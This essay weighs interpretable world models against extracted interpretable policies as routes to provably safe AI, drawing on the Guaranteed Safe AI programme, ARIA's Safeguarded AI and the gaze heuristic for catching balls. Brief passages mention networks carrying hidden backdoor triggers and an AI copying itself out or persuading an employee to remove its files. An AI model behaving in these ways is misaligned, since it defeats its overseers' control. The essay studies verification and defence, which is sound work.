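# Interpretable world models or interpretable policies: which is easier to obtain in a given domain

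## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, responding to the results of its earlier actions. The most capable agents run on large neural networks, and nobody can predict what such a network will do next by looking through the numbers inside it. This makes it hard to prove that an agent is safe, because a proof needs a definite object to reason about. Researchers have proposed using either an interpretable world model, which is a model of the agent's world that people can read and check, or an interpretable policy, which is the agent's own decision rule turned into a form that people can read. Either may be hard to obtain, and which is harder may well depend on what the agent is for.

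### A thermostat as an agent

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A thermostat is enough to introduce it. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* uses one as its first example of a system that mixes on-off switching with continuous change. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. While the heater is off, the temperature x falls at the rate 0.1x, which at 20 degrees is 2 degrees per unit of time. While the heater is on, the temperature changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x, so a room at 20 degrees warms by 3 degrees per unit of time. The heater may come on once the room is below 19 degrees and must be on by 18. It may go off above 21 and must be off by 22.

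The state is whatever matters for what happens next, here the temperature and whether the heater is running. The actions are switching the heater on and switching it off. A transition is the step from one state to the next under a given action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, roughly "heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21". The world model is the pair of rate equations, which describe how the room loses and gains heat but not when to heat it. Someone who moves the thermostat to a draughtier house can keep the policy but needs a new world model.

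Reward is the number that the agent tries to maximize. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines a cost for a thermostat, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost rises when the temperature leaves the desired range. It also rises when the heater turns on, to limit switching.

Real agents seldom observe the whole state. In the thermostat example of *DesCert* (2022), the thermometer measures the temperature at one spot in the room, and more than 0.7 seconds can pass between a threshold crossing and the heater's response. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy more generally, as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible next action. The thermostat's rule is a very simple case because it needs little beyond the latest reading and is almost deterministic.

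A thermostat's policy is also easy to read, whereas most trained agents are black boxes. People can watch what these agents do but cannot read the rule that produces their behavior, because the rule is spread across the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Where the question comes from

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

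Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because designers often cannot justify choosing a single distribution. If nobody knows how draughty the room is, the model can allow every rate of heat loss between 0.05x and 0.2x, and the guarantee then has to hold for all of them. People must also be able to trust the model, so ideally they should be able to understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues place a trained black-box simulator at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited at level 3. This definition excludes many systems now called world models. As Zhu notes, people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, many of which are no easier to understand than the agents that use them.

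A safety specification is a formal statement of what is acceptable. *HyLTL* (2013), a paper on a logic for stating such properties, gives the example of requiring a thermostat much like Henzinger's to keep the room between 15 and 25 degrees. In general, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, such as the probability that the room stays in range.

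The verifier is the procedure that computes or bounds this number. Henzinger's thermostat is small enough to verify by hand. When the heater is off, the room cools until the heater comes on, at 18 degrees or above. When the heater is on, the room warms whenever it is below 50 degrees, and the heater goes off by 22. So the temperature never leaves the range from 18 to 22 degrees, and the requirement holds. Software does this for systems too large to verify by hand. *Improving HyLTL model checking of hybrid systems* (2013) reports running one such package, PhaVer, on the *HyLTL* thermostat. The run confirmed, among other things, that the heater cannot come on above 21 degrees.

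This programme requires a readable world model, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues count the guarantee as obtained if the verifier can establish that the agent, or each of its outputs, meets the specification, even if the agent remains a black box.

Late in its discussion section, the paper concedes that there may be another route, which relies on automated mechanistic interpretability. This is software that works out, from a network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network runs. One could use it to extract an interpretable policy from a black-box agent and prove guarantees about that policy directly, with no separate world model. According to the paper, this may be easier where a good enough world model, or a workable method of verifying against one, is unavailable. It may be harder because a policy can be more complex than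 the world it operates in. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a program that plays it well. The paper leaves open whether an interpretable world model or an interpretable policy is easier to create "in a given domain of operation", calling this "ultimately an empirical question".

That is one paragraph in a long position paper, and it includes no measurements. Still, the restriction to a given domain seems right, and the paper's list of applications supports it. For an AI system that translates programs between languages, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For a system that diagnoses disease, it is a model of the human body and the environmental factors that affect it. It would be surprising if the same answer held for both.

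The question also depends on the word "interpretable", which has no settled meaning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, collects several definitions. On one of them, a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. A safety proof needs something similar: a person, or a proof tool that a person trusts, must be able to follow the world model or policy and predict its output. A proof tool may easily handle a rule with ten thousand branches that most people couldn't follow. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people don't have to read the resulting proof either, as long as they understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

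### What "easier" can mean

Calling a policy or a world model easier can mean that its description is shorter. Even this is hard to measure. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks and compared their readability without using human readers. They first rewrote each policy as plain step-by-step Python, because otherwise policies of very different sizes appeared equally readable. They then used the size of the program as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it, and the time it took to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision.

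The two measures gave different results. Decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-no tests, beat small neural networks on time, but on size the networks could beat trees with a similar number of parameters. This is because a single decision follows only one path through the tree. A balanced tree with 127 tests, for example, uses seven of them to choose an action. So a tree can be easy to follow for one decision but tedious to read as a whole.

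"Easier" can also mean taking less labour and computing to produce, which depends a lot on what is already available. Kohler and colleagues imitated networks that other people had trained, so their effort does not include the training. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, built on large language models, that write policies after reading the source code of a simulated environment. It reports that they match or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. The paper measures experience in steps of interaction with the environment, which leaves out the computing that the language model uses. The agents were also given the source code, which does not exist for a real setting such as a hospital ward.

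A world model's accuracy is measured against the world, while an extracted policy's is measured against the agent it came from. The policy's fidelity is the share of cases in which both choose the same action. Small errors in a world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At one error in a thousand steps, a proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance that the specification holds.

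How much fidelity matters depends on which policy is deployed. If the extracted policy replaces the network, the proof applies to the deployed policy even where it disagreed with the network. If the network stays in use and the extracted policy only describes it, the proof doesn't cover the network's behavior wherever the two disagree.

Replacement can reduce performance. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Kohler and colleagues could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward. In Seaquest, an Atari game whose state they describe with 180 numbers, none of their small policies reached the score that counts as solving the game. With a world model, the difficulty is different. Zhang and colleagues point out that knowing how an environment works is not enough to determine how to act in it. A world model therefore also needs either a planner, a program that searches the model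 for good actions, or an agent whose actions the verifier can check. Performance can still suffer if the search is poor or the check rejects useful actions along with dangerous ones.

The last consideration is how long a proof takes. Kohler and colleagues give an example from LunarLander, which is to check whether there is any state close to the ground in which the policy would push the lander downwards. They ran 500 random queries of this general form per environment on their small neural networks and found that verification time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. They did not compare verification times between trees and networks, because the two need different proof software and the times would not be very comparable. A query like this concerns only what the policy does in a state, whereas a proof about whether the lander crashes must also account for how the lander moves.

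Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract world model may be easier to verify against, but its predictions may be less accurate. Henzinger classifies models like his thermostat by which questions about their behaviour an algorithm can answer. For some classes, there are questions that no algorithm can answer, however much computing power it has. A world model can therefore be short, readable and accurate but still hard to prove theorems about.

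### Three ways to an interpretable policy

The most familiar way is distillation from behaviour. In the version that Kohler and colleagues use most, the trained network first acts in the environment while a program records each state and the action the network chose there. The program then fits a simple policy, such as a decision tree, to these records. Next, the tree acts, and the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each state the tree reaches. The program adds these states and actions to the records, fits a new tree, and repeats the cycle. The repetition matters because an imperfect copy reaches states that the network never reached, which the first records don't cover.

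Dalrymple and colleagues' alternative would involve reading the network's weights. They speak of using this to "distill" learned algorithms into verifiable code, but distillation usually works only from a network's answers, while their procedure also looks inside the network. The difference matters for rare behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a network can carry a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, which is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger. A tree distilled from ordinary behaviour would lack the backdoor, which is good if the tree replaces the network but dangerous if people treat the tree as evidence about the network. Reading the weights means examining where the backdoor is, but might still miss it.

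In direct synthesis, a person or a program writes or learns an interpretable policy without starting from a black-box agent. Zhang and colleagues work this way. Their coding agent studies the environment's source code, writes a policy as a program, tests it and revises it. The language model behind the coding agent is itself a black box, but the finished program runs without it.

Learning an understandable policy directly is an established approach. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 54 works that do this and 34 that fit an understandable substitute to an opaque policy. The first figure is somewhat high because it includes 20 works on policies built up from sub-tasks, only 12 of which aimed for interpretability. Without the other eight, direct learning still has 46 works to 34.

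Only distillation and reading the weights extract anything from a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their alternative as extraction, but their closing question is about creating interpretable policies, which could include direct synthesis. Their section on verifiers also lists AI-written programs alongside mechanistic interpretability as ways of replacing a network with verifiable code. Success at direct synthesis is good evidence that a domain has readable policies that work and are practical to produce. It is little help to someone who has to vouch for a network already in use. It also doesn't always show that policies are easier to obtain than world models. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the coding agent started from a readable world model, so producing the policy took work beyond that needed to obtain the model.

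## The case for building an interpretable world model

Dalrymple and colleagues favour the world model, mainly because the rules of a domain can be much simpler than the skill of acting well in it. The rules of chess fill a few pages and are a complete world model, whereas a program that plays well has to tell good moves from bad ones in positions nobody has seen before. The paper's other example is geometry. Euclid's axioms are short and determine which steps a proof may take, but a program that proves theorems from them also has to choose among those steps, which can mean deciding what extra lines to draw.

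If other domains are like chess and geometry, people will find a model of the agent's world easier to interpret than the agent's policy. But both examples come with their rules already written. People wrote down the rules of chess long before anyone programmed a computer to play it, so obtaining this world model takes no work. No one has written such rules for a hospital or a power grid. Even for chess and geometry, the claim that a good policy has to be complex needs testing.

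Some proofs are hard even when the rules are short. In chess, it is easy to prove that a program never makes an illegal move, but nobody has proved that any program never loses from the starting position.

The idea predates *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An earlier forum proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, includes a "Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis", which claims that people can train a purely predictive world model that covers enough of the critical dynamics to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that a group of humans can fully understand this model in the way that humans understand existing science. No one person would have to understand the whole model, just as no single scientist understands all of physics. The proposal still treats the hypothesis as speculative. The best precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of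 the game, but nobody trained that model to be readable.

### What the model can leave out

Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, argues in a separate forum comment for a guarantee that works even if the agent stays a black box. For some tasks, an interpretable program may not exist or may be infeasible to find, even with help from powerful AI. Developers would then have to accept some uninterpretable components to stay competitive. The same worry applies to world models, though, since people also have to find an interpretable model of a complicated world.

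A world model can also be reused. A company that replaces its agent every year can keep the world model and the specification and redo only the proof, whereas a company that extracts policies has to start again with each new network. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that spreading the cost in this way weakens the commercial incentive to evade safety measures. The saving is largest when new agents act like the old ones. A more capable agent may take actions that the people who built the model never considered, and then someone has to extend it.

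The model also needs to include only what is relevant to the specification. If the specification is about the temperature of a room, the model can leave out the colour of the walls. It can leave out the people in the room too, unless they open the windows.

The model can be imprecise about the things it covers. Ammann distinguishes a sound model, in which every statement is true, from a complete one, from which every truth follows. A safety guarantee needs soundness, not completeness. For example, a sound model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a part's temperature is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat.

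Her example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a crude model can support good play, but it is weak evidence about safety. As Ammann says, nobody has certified how far the spring model can deviate from the real contact, and losing a point does no harm.

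To deal with errors in the model, Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they diverge, a simpler and more cautious backup controller takes over. The verifier then has to prove only that, over the next two time steps or so, the main agent will keep the system in a condition from which the backup could bring it to safety. Short proofs alone don't stop errors from accumulating, because five hundred two-step proofs still cover a thousand steps. The monitor has to catch the errors in between, and the backup has to be safe even though the model has just turned out to be wrong.

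### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to obtain a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table below applies each level to the thermostat.

| Level | World model | Thermostat example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the agent's training. | A network learns to run the heater from recordings of past winters. |
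| 1 | The model is a trained black-box simulator. | A second network learns to predict the next temperature. |
| 2 | Machine learning generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already trust. | Engineers check that Newton's law of cooling ranks high among the candidates. |
| 3 | Human experts audit the causal models in full. | A heating engineer checks every equation and constant. |
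| 4 | A formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physics. | The proof derives limits on heat loss from the physics of the walls and the air. |
| 5 | The specification has to hold in every possible world, so there is no need for a model of the actual one. | The control program never sends "on" and "off" together, whatever the room does. |

At level 1, a guarantee about one black box depends on another black box. At level 2, people test the learned models but don't read all of them, so only models at level 3 and above can be called fully interpretable. Levels 4 and 5 give more assurance but suit fewer problems. It isn't currently feasible to derive a model of a hospital from fundamental physics, and a specification that holds in every possible world can't include much about patients.

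### People as part of the world

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model, and most agents that matter will act around people. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can list what people might do, without probabilities, instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to prove that the agent is safe for every item on the list. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic. The rules of chess are an example, since they define which replies are open to an opponent but not which one the opponent will choose.

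This approach can force a car to drive very slowly. Suppose that a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and that a pedestrian standing at the kerb could be in its path half a second after starting to move. To be safe whatever the pedestrian does, the car must always be able either to stop before it reaches the pedestrian or to get past within half a second. Ignoring the car's length and reaction time, stopping from a speed of v metres per second takes v²/10 metres, and in half a second the car covers v/2 metres. Above 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres an hour, v²/10 is larger than v/2, so there are distances at which the car can do neither. The car therefore can't safely go faster than that. If the modeller allows for a pedestrian who needs only a fifth of a second, the limit drops to about 7 kilometres an hour.

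The proof is worthless if the list of possible human actions omits something people actually do, and every addition makes the agent slower or less useful. The list is manageable for pedestrians because the human body limits what they can do. It is much harder to write for an AI that gives advice, because people could do almost anything with the advice. The paper's answer works for such an AI only if the specification concerns something narrower than the consequences of the advice.

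### Whether the model has to be as capable as the agent

Skalse announced Dalrymple and colleagues' paper on the AI Alignment Forum in May 2024. In the discussion on the related forum LessWrong, a commenter (probably the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt) argued that building a good enough world model by hand was very likely to be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour.

The argument starts from an AI that writes software. Some programs contain zero-days, security flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The world model has to distinguish these programs from safe ones, because otherwise a cautious verifier would reject all code and the AI would be useless. But the commenter wrote in the thread under Dalrymple and colleagues that this "probably requires nearly as much intelligence as our AI has". Making the model more conservative would not help, because the difficulty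 is getting it to predict anything well at all. If this is right, the world model loses much of its advantage, because someone would have to build a readable model about as capable as the agent, which may be no easier than making the agent itself readable.

Skalse replied that the model only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification, and only for the outputs the agent may produce. The commenter answered that those variables can depend on anything else in the world. For example, predicting only the lower-case version of scientific papers is no easier than predicting text in general.

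Skalse then pointed to existing proofs. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. Skalse thought that a specification such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might likewise need only a modest model.

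The commenter accepted that such checks are useful but asked for a case where a new world model would let people verify something that existing tools cannot. A readable model only as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be of little use, so the model would have to be either smarter or very different in kind. Skalse chose the second option and said that a model for safety proofs should be "narrow but deep". Skalse's example was a detailed model of the human body that people might use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. An AI that develops drugs could know many things that this model leaves out.

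Skalse's reply is strongest where the rest of the world can affect the outcome only through a few channels that engineers can measure or limit. An earthquake reaches a bridge as movement of the ground, so once engineers have chosen the movement to design for, they can ignore most of what caused it. A cryptographic proof assumes limits on an attacker's computing power and access, whoever the attacker is. The proof doesn't cover cases outside those assumptions, such as a user giving away the password. The specification against self-copying has the same weakness. Engineers can use a model of the computer's network connections to rule out escape over the network, but the model doesn't cover an employee whom the AI persuades to carry the files out.

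The human body is a much weaker example. Skalse conceded that no such model exists and that, if it did, nobody could yet compute with it at the necessary scale. A drug can affect many organs, the liver turns it into other substances, and patients differ. The commenter's point about intermediate variables fully applies here. Still, the claim that the model must match the agent is too strong, because the model only has to be good within one domain. It wouldn't need to cover law or programming, however skilled the agent was at them. This helps little if the agent only designs drugs, because most of its skill is predicting what chemicals do in the body. A bigger help might be that the verifier can reject many harmless drugs, as long as enough useful ones pass.

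The zero-day example is less damaging than it first appears, because a verifier can require the AI to supply a proof with each program and reject any program without one. The verifier then doesn't have to find the flaws itself, and checking a proof takes very little intelligence. But this is verification with conventional tools, which the commenter had already accepted as useful. The exchange leaves open whether anyone can build a readable model that extends such proofs to a domain where they are now impossible.

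### What became of Safeguarded AI

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding since mid-2024. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann directs it now. The original plan was to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", ARIA's term for an AI system to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

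Much of the early work went into defining the language in which people would write the models. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine other teams worked on applications. One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, it has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. It is also working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems, but ARIA doesn't describe a deployed agent with a safety guarantee.

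ARIA then changed course twice. First it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop machine learning specifically for the programme and put the money into software tools for modelling and proof. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

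ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. ARIA says that this aim rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that the hypothesis has since proved false. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end.

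Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026, in the second version of the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, though it still includes world models. The planned modelling language should handle uncertainty whether or not people can express it as probabilities. A model needs this to list human actions without predicting them. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools, but the thesis still describes the main components as yet to be delivered.

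The new funding for applications goes to software and hardware, with ARIA spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade systems secure. The appeal is that AI could reduce the work verification takes, as Ammann explains in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day. AI is now making proofs easier to find. On a 2025 benchmark of more than twelve thousand specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Ammann adds that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

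ARIA does not say it made the changes because world models proved too difficult to build, but the programme has moved most of its new application money to the area where the LessWrong commenter already expected proofs to work. If AI makes it easy to verify an operating system, that will be valuable, but it will provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a trustworthy model of a patient or a city. The supply-chain work comes closer to testing that.

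Ammann suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct. Consistency is a much weaker property, since a consistent climate model can still predict the wrong temperatures. She leaves open how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity, and whether ARIA should fund another round of applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

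## The case for extracting an interpretable policy

Even if nobody can write a trustworthy model of a patient or a city, it may still be possible to interpret the agent that acts on it. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, propose using machines to interpret such agents. They expect neural networks to discover how to do difficult tasks, but they would deploy ordinary code that comes with a proof instead of the networks themselves, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily.

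### Extract, rewrite, prove and replace

A network first learns to do a task well. A second AI then uses mechanistic interpretability to extract the network's algorithm and rewrites it as conventional code. People write a specification with help from AI, and an AI searches for a proof that the code meets it. Once it finds one, the code replaces the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs only programs that come with a valid proof.

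They consider a shortcut in which an AI writes down its own skill as code, much as physicists write down how objects fall. But they worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can do this for everything it knows, and that by then it may be too late. A second AI could perhaps start earlier, because it can inspect every weight and the activity of every neuron in the first, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

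Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect conventional code to perform any worse than the network it replaces. They argue that networks are good at learning because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so training can improve a network step by step, which isn't possible with a Python program. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and conventional code can then run the same algorithm just as efficiently.

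Anyone can turn a network into conventional code by listing its additions and multiplications, but the result is as unreadable as the network. Extracting an interpretable policy requires a readable program that performs as well as the network. None of the small policies that Kohler and colleagues tried in Seaquest solved the game, which suggests that making a policy readable can make it perform worse.

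### Why a proof can be hard to find and easy to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check it one step at a time. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With two choices at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion candidates.

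The search is much easier if the problem splits into parts. Two separate proofs of 20 steps each have about two million candidates in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to help with software, because good programmers build large programs out of small functions and have a reason to think each one is correct. Code extracted from a network may not split as easily into small functions.

They also argue that a safe system must have a proof of its safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if no such proof exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe. This is right in principle, since one could check every state. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the proof could be far too long for anyone to find.

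In 2023 the most encouraging evidence was a system that had proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that proofs about programs would follow, and the more recent verification benchmark that Ammann cites suggests they were largely right. But that benchmark only tests whether AI models can write new code to meet a specification. Recovering code from a network is the less tested part of the proposal.

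To test extraction, Tegmark and Omohundro ask for a benchmark with known answers. Each problem would pair an algorithm, ideally one with verified code, with a network trained on examples that the algorithm produced. The tool would get the network, and perhaps the training data, and would have to recover the algorithm or an equivalent one. (MIPS, which Tegmark and others published in 2024, was an early tool of this kind.)

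Their example is Quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one entry, separating the smaller entries from the larger ones and repeating this on each part. The network is trained only on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, so it may well learn another method, such as counting how many entries are smaller than each one. The tool should then recover the counting method. A good score would show that extraction works when a short algorithm for the task exists, but it would be little evidence that extraction works for tasks such as diagnosing disease, where nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

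### Catching a ball without predicting its flight

Extracting an interpretable policy is most attractive where the world is too complicated to model but good behaviour in it is simple. The standard example is the gaze heuristic, a rule for catching a ball.

To calculate where a ball will land, a fielder would need to know its speed, launch angle and the effect of air resistance, which can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, point out that fielders have at best crude estimates of these. Balls that will land 5 metres in front of a fielder and 5 metres behind follow almost the same path for the first 0.84 seconds. By then, the fielders in their study had set off in the right direction for 74 per cent of their catches.

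In popular accounts, the fielder runs to keep the ball at a constant angle. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020), for example, describes fielders as adjusting their speed to fix the ball's position in their visual field. McLeod and Dienes call a constant angle "a poor strategy". While the ball is rising, the fielder can keep the angle constant only by backing away, even if the ball will land in front of them.

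The rule they found evidence for allows the angle to rise. It uses the tangent of the angle, which is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance. Seville Chapman had shown in 1968 that, without air resistance, this tangent rises at a constant rate for a fielder standing where the ball will land. If the flight lasts T seconds and the ball's horizontal speed is v, then after t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the landing point is v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives gt/(2v), which grows steadily with time. The table shows what three stationary fielders would see if someone threw a ball at 45 degrees and 20 metres per second.

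| Where the fielder stands | Rise in the tangent in the first second | Rise in the next second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m too far back | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| At the landing point | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 m too far forward | 0.43 | 0.73 |

So a fielder should run forward if the rise is slowing down and backward if it is speeding up, and then adjust speed to keep it steady. McLeod and Dienes explain why this works even with air resistance. If the tangent rises at a steady rate, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down. The ball's height is then zero, so the horizontal distance must be zero too, which means the fielder has reached the ball.

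This proof about a readable policy is short and needs almost no physics, but it assumes that the ball is travelling towards the fielder and that the fielder can run fast enough.

McLeod and Dienes tested whether people use the rule by filming six skilled catchers while a machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each. The catchers' running speeds varied a lot. They accelerated throughout long runs, but sped up and then slowed down on short ones. Yet the tangent's acceleration stayed close to zero, and differed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches. When the machine sent the ball on a higher, slower arc to a similar place, the fielder ran more slowly instead of going there early and waiting. This suggests that fielders don't know where the ball will land, although McLeod and Dienes say they did not test this directly. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) mentions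 further support from dogs catching Frisbees and from working mobile robots.

### The dispute over how people catch

Under a rival rule, fielders run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. McLeod, Reed and Dienes reply in *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* that data from the rule's own proponents count against it, because the rule would have sent the fielder forward when a ball was going to land behind them.

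The more serious challenge is that people do predict. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues hold that fielders look at the ball, work out where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) tested a model that combines prediction with continuous visual guidance. Their simulated fielder keeps updating a prediction of the landing point from what it sees, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. They put people in virtual reality and made gravity up to 10 per cent stronger or weaker than on Earth. When gravity was stronger, the participants' paths to balls landing in front of them curved more, as the predictive model implied, whereas a version of the gaze rule implied that they would curve less.

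This is good evidence that people use some knowledge of gravity, at least in this setting. But the study has data from only 11 people, who had to move just 3 metres, and the simulated balls met no air resistance. Aguado and López-Moliner found the two models almost indistinguishable at normal gravity.

Which method people use matters little to an engineer. The rule works because of its geometry, and a robot could follow it even if no human ever has. It also needs no change if gravity changes, whereas a predictive model has to learn the new value.

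The example is less useful as a case of a world too complex to model, because McLeod and Dienes modelled the ball's flight with a simple formula for air resistance. Once fitted to each flight, their model was accurate to within about 3 per cent on duration and 1 per cent on distance, but a fielder can't measure the inputs in time to use it. The rule leaves out things that a safety specification might need, such as how to avoid running into a wall or a team-mate. It also may not determine whether a fielder runs, since *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) concludes that people don't use it to judge whether they can reach a ball.

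### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and includes every detail, so a robot doesn't need an internal copy if it can sense the right things often enough. The paper describes Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices. Once Herbert had lined itself up with a can, the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped turning and started to reach, without a command from a central program.

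Brooks's claim is convincing for tasks like this, where a robot can sense a problem early enough to correct it. It doesn't hold when the harm comes long after the action. An AI that prescribes a drug can't wait to observe the liver damage, so somebody has to predict it.

Engineers designed Herbert's controllers by hand, and Chapman derived the catching rule from geometry, so neither example involves extraction. They are evidence that simple policies can work in complicated surroundings, but not that a trained network contains a simple policy.

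### Whether a network's algorithm has a short description

The main objection to extraction is that the network's policy may have no short description. A network that catches balls might use thousands of slightly different responses, depending on the ball's flight, instead of one rule. Any description much shorter than the network would then leave out some of its behaviour.

Defenders can answer that a network that does well in situations it wasn't trained on must be using patterns that many situations share. Chess, for example, has more than 10^40 possible positions, so a network with a billion weights can't have stored a move for each.

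This argument is sound, but it only shows that the policy is much shorter than a list of every position and its best move. A network with a billion weights is already shorter than that list. The patterns could number in the millions, with exceptions to each. English spelling has regularities too, but a complete description of them and their exceptions would still be very long. Some tasks, such as winning at Nim, do have short rules, but generalisation alone doesn't show that a given task is one of them.

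Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that human brains are black boxes, yet scientists have written down some of what they know as equations, so knowledge can sometimes be extracted from a black box. But people are much better at stating the laws of motion than at explaining how they recognise a face, and many of the skills that networks learn are more like recognising faces.

Their direct evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability. They write that networks "aren't irreducible blobs", pointing out that researchers keep finding the same kinds of circuit in different language models and can sometimes break a model down into modules. These findings make it more likely that a network has a description shorter than its weights, but they cover only parts of networks. As of 2023, nobody had recovered the whole policy of a capable agent this way, so the claim that better tools will do so is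 a forecast.

Developers could also train networks to be simpler from the start. Inspired by the gaze heuristic, Pacelli and Majumdar split a robot's policy into two networks. The first reduces the robot's sensor readings to a few internal variables, and the second uses only those variables to choose actions. Training minimises β × (expected cost) + (information), where the cost measures how badly the robot does its task and the information measures how much the internal variables reveal about the true state. A larger β puts more weight on doing the task well.

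They tested this in simulation on tasks that included catching a ball and grasping objects. The resulting policies were often much less sensitive than conventionally trained ones to sensor noise and irrelevant changes, such as a different background. So some tasks need only a little of the available information. That should make extraction easier, since the policy depends on less. But both halves are still neural networks, and a network can compute a very complicated function of a few numbers.

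### Holding both views

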